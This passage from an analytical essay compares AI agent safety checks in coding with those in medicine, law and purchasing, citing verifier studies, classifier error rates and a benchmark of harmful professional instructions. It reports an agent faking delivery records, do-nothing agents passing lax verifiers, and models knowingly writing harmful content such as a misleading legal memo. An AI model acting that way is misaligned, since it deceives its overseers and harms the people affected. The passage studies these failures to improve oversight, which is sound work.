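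The rule also has to be correct. Rana and Ivanov warn that a verifier (a program that judges whether an agent completed a task) can match its instructions perfectly and still misrepresent the business. They cite an airline customer service test in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks because the verifier accepted empty responses.

### Opponents and signatures

An opponent can make mistakes easier or harder to find, depending on whether they gain by revealing or hiding them. Skilled lawyers read the other side's document in both the Sullivan & Cromwell case and the freezer example. Boies Schiller had a reason to expose the invented citations in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion, but the supermarket's lawyers had a reason to keep quiet about the missing cap.

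Legal sign-off seems to establish who is responsible for errors more reliably than it prevents them. Courts can fine lawyers who sign false briefs, but lawyers still file them. Utah no longer threatens discipline for many prescription renewals, but as of the latest reports doctors were still approving each one in advance, so there is no evidence yet of how renewals turn out without that threat.

### The same error rates in a clinic

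Severity is hard to separate from reversibility, because the worst mistakes are often permanent. Two drugs on Utah's list help separate them. The same agent handled the blood pressure drug lisinopril and the heart rhythm drug flecainide, and nobody can take back either pill once a patient has swallowed it. The state proposed removing flecainide but not lisinopril, presumably because a mistake with flecainide can do more harm.

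Suppose a medical classifier had the same error rates as the coding classifier and checked 10,000 renewals a month, ten of them dangerous. The clinic could use both stages or only the fast filter.

| | Both stages | Fast filter alone |
|---|---|---|
| Safe renewals blocked | 40 | 849 |
| Dangerous renewals allowed | 1.7 | 0.7 |

In coding, 40 false blocks usually lead to 40 retries. But a prescription-renewal agent has no other safe way to renew a prescription, so a doctor has to handle each blocked request. If that takes two days per request, some patients may run out of pills. The 1.7 misses add up to about 20 dangerous renewals a year, and a patient may take the pills for weeks before anyone notices.

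Using only the fast filter would stop about one more dangerous renewal a month but send about 800 more safe ones to doctors. That is probably too many if the danger is a mild rash, but it may be worthwhile if it is a fatal bleed. Neither harm can be undone the way a file edit can, so the acceptable error rate has to depend on severity.

The real miss rate in medicine could also be much higher. Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch actions that go beyond what the user allowed and actions with wider effects than the agent accounted for. Renewing a drug after overlooking a blood test fits neither category, since the patient asked for the renewal and the drug is on the list. The classifier also doesn't receive the files the agent has opened, which is a protection in coding but would hide the blood test in a clinic.

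### Is coding an exception or just first?

Haldar argues in *Coding Agents Are Outliers* that coding is unlike most other work. Code gives quick, clear signs of success or failure. The people who build models also use them to write code, so they notice the faults. The internet contains both code and descriptions of how programmers test, review and release it. In most other fields, Haldar argues, much of the knowledge that experts need is not written down.

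He also thinks many fields need a fixed sequence of steps more than an agent that makes its own plans. Walmart's software negotiates within preset rules, so it is closer to this advice than the shop agent was.

Some of these advantages come from code itself, such as the ability to run it and see what happens. Others are historical, such as the fact that model builders are programmers, which could matter less as other professions start using agents.

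Sam's *Code Goes First* describes coding as a preview of other knowledge work. Code is text, much of it is online, and programmers already had good tools for moving it around. Developers are now building similar tools for other fields. The blog post *technology adoption throughout history* (2026) compares software engineers to the mathematicians and physicists who were the first to use computers. They needed computers before other people did, but they didn't think computers were only for mathematics.

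Partee (2026), co-founder of the agent software company Arcade.dev, claims that the design of coding agents suits any complex work. He writes, "Swap out the compiler for a CRM and you've got a sales agent." A compiler translates code into a form that a computer can run, and a CRM stores a company's customer records.

The Odoo trials similarly replaced the compiler with a business database. The agents could still use tools and retry, and they handled easy orders well. But a business database accepts many faulty decisions without raising the kind of error a compiler gives for many faulty programs. Partee may be right that the same agent design works in other fields, but the agent also needs feedback when it makes a mistake.

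Usage data offer little support for the idea that engineers' skill decided the outcome. Anthropic's economic research finds that people in every major occupation succeed at coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers. If engineers' skill were the main cause, other people should do much worse. The same research found people using agents more for data analysis and ordinary documents. But the research measured success using evidence such as passing tests, which legal and medical work often lacks.

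Companies can train models on code partly because tests can grade the results automatically, so easy checking helps attract investment. Money alone doesn't seem to be enough, since hospitals have used medication alerts for years and doctors still dismiss most of them. If better models and tools caused the recent decline in invented citations, that decline is better evidence that other fields can catch up with coding. They will probably catch up first on mistakes that a program can detect with a lookup, and much later on mistakes that appear only when a patient gets worse or a contract ends in a dispute.

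### Building the missing checks

Programmers had to write their tests, so perhaps other fields only need to write theirs. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes such tests automatically. A coding agent reads a task and the starting files or database, then writes a verifier for other agents' attempts without seeing a correct answer or any of the attempts.

Zhang and colleagues, from ByteDance and two US universities, gave the coding agent three kinds of help:

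- **Evidence list.** This tells the agent what the verifier will be able to see. If no evidence can settle a requirement, the agent must leave it unchecked.
- **Rule library.** This contains 19,603 rules that tasks may leave unstated, about 96% of them from law and finance.
- **Writing principles.** There are nine, including that a verifier must fail an agent that only claims success, and must pass a correct answer in an unexpected form.

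In one bank task, an agent had to check a customer's identity. An ordinary coding agent wrote a verifier that accepted a conversation in which the customer gave her date of birth. The Veritas verifier required a record of the identity check in the bank's database, and it correctly failed an attempt that lacked this record.

Relying on the database works only if the agent can't put false records in it. One of Rana and Ivanov's agents entered false records about its deliveries.

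Zhang and colleagues measured how often the verifiers agreed with each test's official grader. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If half the attempts are correct and the verifier passes half, a score of 0.79 means about 89% agreement, and 0.47 means about 73%. Missing verdicts count as errors. The table compares Veritas with seven ordinary coding agents that used the same model.

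| Type of task | Veritas | Best ordinary coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Airline and bank customer service | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Software repair | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Scientific computing | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Command-line work | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The library has 8,821 legal rules, but none of the scored tests was a legal task. Removing the library lowered the customer service score from 0.79 to 0.47, so supplying unstated rules can help. However, the bank rules were the titles of the test's own policy documents, and the airline rules came from other tasks in the same test. Each task also included its author's description of what it was testing. Lawyers rarely give an agent such complete information when they ask it to revise a contract.

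Veritas's lead is also uncertain. It led the best ordinary agent by 0.061, but two runs of one ordinary agent on the customer service tasks differed by 0.083. When both systems used GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's coding tool beat Veritas on the other three types of task. On customer service, the model produced too few verifiers with either system to compare them.

The verifiers' main fault was rejecting correct work. On command-line tasks, Veritas accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, though it rejected 97% of the attempts that did nothing. A coding agent might lose time on needless retries, but a verifier with the same rejection rate would send more than half of a renewal agent's good decisions to a doctor. Most of the test attempts were artificial, such as empty runs or damaged copies of the right answer, so real mistakes may be harder to catch.

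### Safety training and professional work

Developers can also train models to refuse harmful work, which might reduce the need for outside checks. *SafePro* (Zhou, Jangam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents refuse such work by giving them 275 harmful instructions from nine sectors of the economy. The researchers made 195 by adding a harmful request to an ordinary work task and wrote the other 80 from scratch. One instruction is to write a legal memo that plays down a company's privacy violations so the law firm can keep the company as a client. An AI judge decided whether the agent had done the harmful part.

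The table gives the share of instructions on which agents behaved unsafely. The averages are calculated from the eight models' rates because some averages printed in the paper differ from the calculated ones by more than four percentage points.

| Sector | Instructions | Average unsafe rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 33 | 60% | 30% to 82% |
| Wholesale | 31 | 58% | 36% to 77% |
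| Manufacturing | 31 | 56% | 39% to 77% |
| Retail | 31 | 56% | 16% to 77% |
| Information | 24 | 54% | 8% to 79% |
| Health care and social assistance | 25 | 53% | 20% to 84% |
| Real estate | 43 | 53% | 19% to 84% |
| Finance | 22 | 45% | 14% to 91% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 35 | 39% | 14% to 57% |

The choice of model mattered more than the sector. There are no separate results for law or purchasing, and the numbers are too small to rank the sectors with confidence. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may refuse more often. For example, GPT-5.2 behaved unsafely on 33% of the instructions, compared with 47% for GPT-5.

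Models often recognized a harmful instruction but followed it anyway. When Zhou and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash directly whether the instructions were unsafe, it identified 73% of the harmful ones. When it had to do the work, it avoided the harmful part only 33% of the time. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were 92% and 78%. Adding a general safety instruction to the agent's prompt helped only modestly.

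A separate check of the instruction might therefore work better than relying on the agent to refuse. When the researchers also supplied definitions of the risks, the three models they tested identified 88% to 92% of the harmful instructions. Two smaller models designed as safety filters identified only 51% and 11%, so the check needs a capable model.

The coding classifier might not catch these instructions, because it treats a user's explicit request as permission, and here the harmful request comes from the user. Anthropic has added a category of actions the classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets to outsiders. A similar ban on misleading legal memos would be harder to enforce, because a program would have to determine what the memo should have said.

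SafePro tests whether a model refuses harmful instructions, so it doesn't measure mistakes on harmless ones, such as the purchasing manager's request for American suppliers. A model that refused every instruction in SafePro could still order from a German supplier by mistake.

### What the comparison can't separate

The table has only ten rows, while seven features would give 128 possible combinations even if each were simply present or absent. Several features also occur together. Medical work, for example, often combines incomplete records, slow results, severe harms and strict laws, so a poor result in medicine doesn't show which of them caused it.

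The cases also used different systems. Zhu and Cai treat an agent's performance as the result of the model, the software around it, the environment it works in, and the person or institution that gives it authority. All four differed between AI Consult and the shop agent. The software can greatly affect performance even when the model stays the same. Among the seven ordinary coding agents in the Veritas study, customer service scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.73.

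The way an agent reaches a system also affects how well it performs. In Rana and Ivanov's tests, GPT-5.5 did far better writing code than using a web browser. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 60.7% of the tasks at least once in five attempts with code, at $5.37 per task, and 44.3% with a browser, at $76.88 per task. A company that tested only GPT-5.5 in a browser might wrongly conclude that purchasing was too hard for agents.

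Much of the evidence comes from companies with something to gain. Anthropic tested its own classifier, OpenAI paid for the first Kenyan study, and Doctronic's own doctors reviewed its agent. Court decisions have the opposite bias because they record failures and leave out the lawyers who checked their citations. Comparisons within one study, such as the one between a misspelled field and a foreign supplier in Odoo, are therefore more reliable than comparisons between professions.

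### Questions for judging a proposed transfer

Zhu and Cai suggest giving an agent more scope only when there is evidence of clear limits on its authority, ways to detect failure, safe recovery and effective human control. The cases turn this into more specific questions:

1. **What happens if nobody runs the check?** A program stops without its package, but a court accepts a brief with an invented case.
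2. **Can the check see the fact that matters?** Neither Doctronic's agent nor the reviewing doctor could see the low potassium result in the example.
3. **Does the system enforce the rule, and can the agent change the data behind it?** Odoo accepted foreign suppliers, and it let an agent record parts that had not arrived.
4. **What is the most that one mistake can cost before someone can stop it?** The hotel can answer in dollars, but a clinic usually can't.
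5. **Who waits when the check is wrong?** A coding agent tries again, while a patient may run out of pills.
6. **Who gains if the mistake stays hidden?** The supermarket in the freezer example would gain from the missing liability cap.
7. **How many known mistakes did the reviewers catch?** Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and nobody has published a comparable figure for partners who review contracts.
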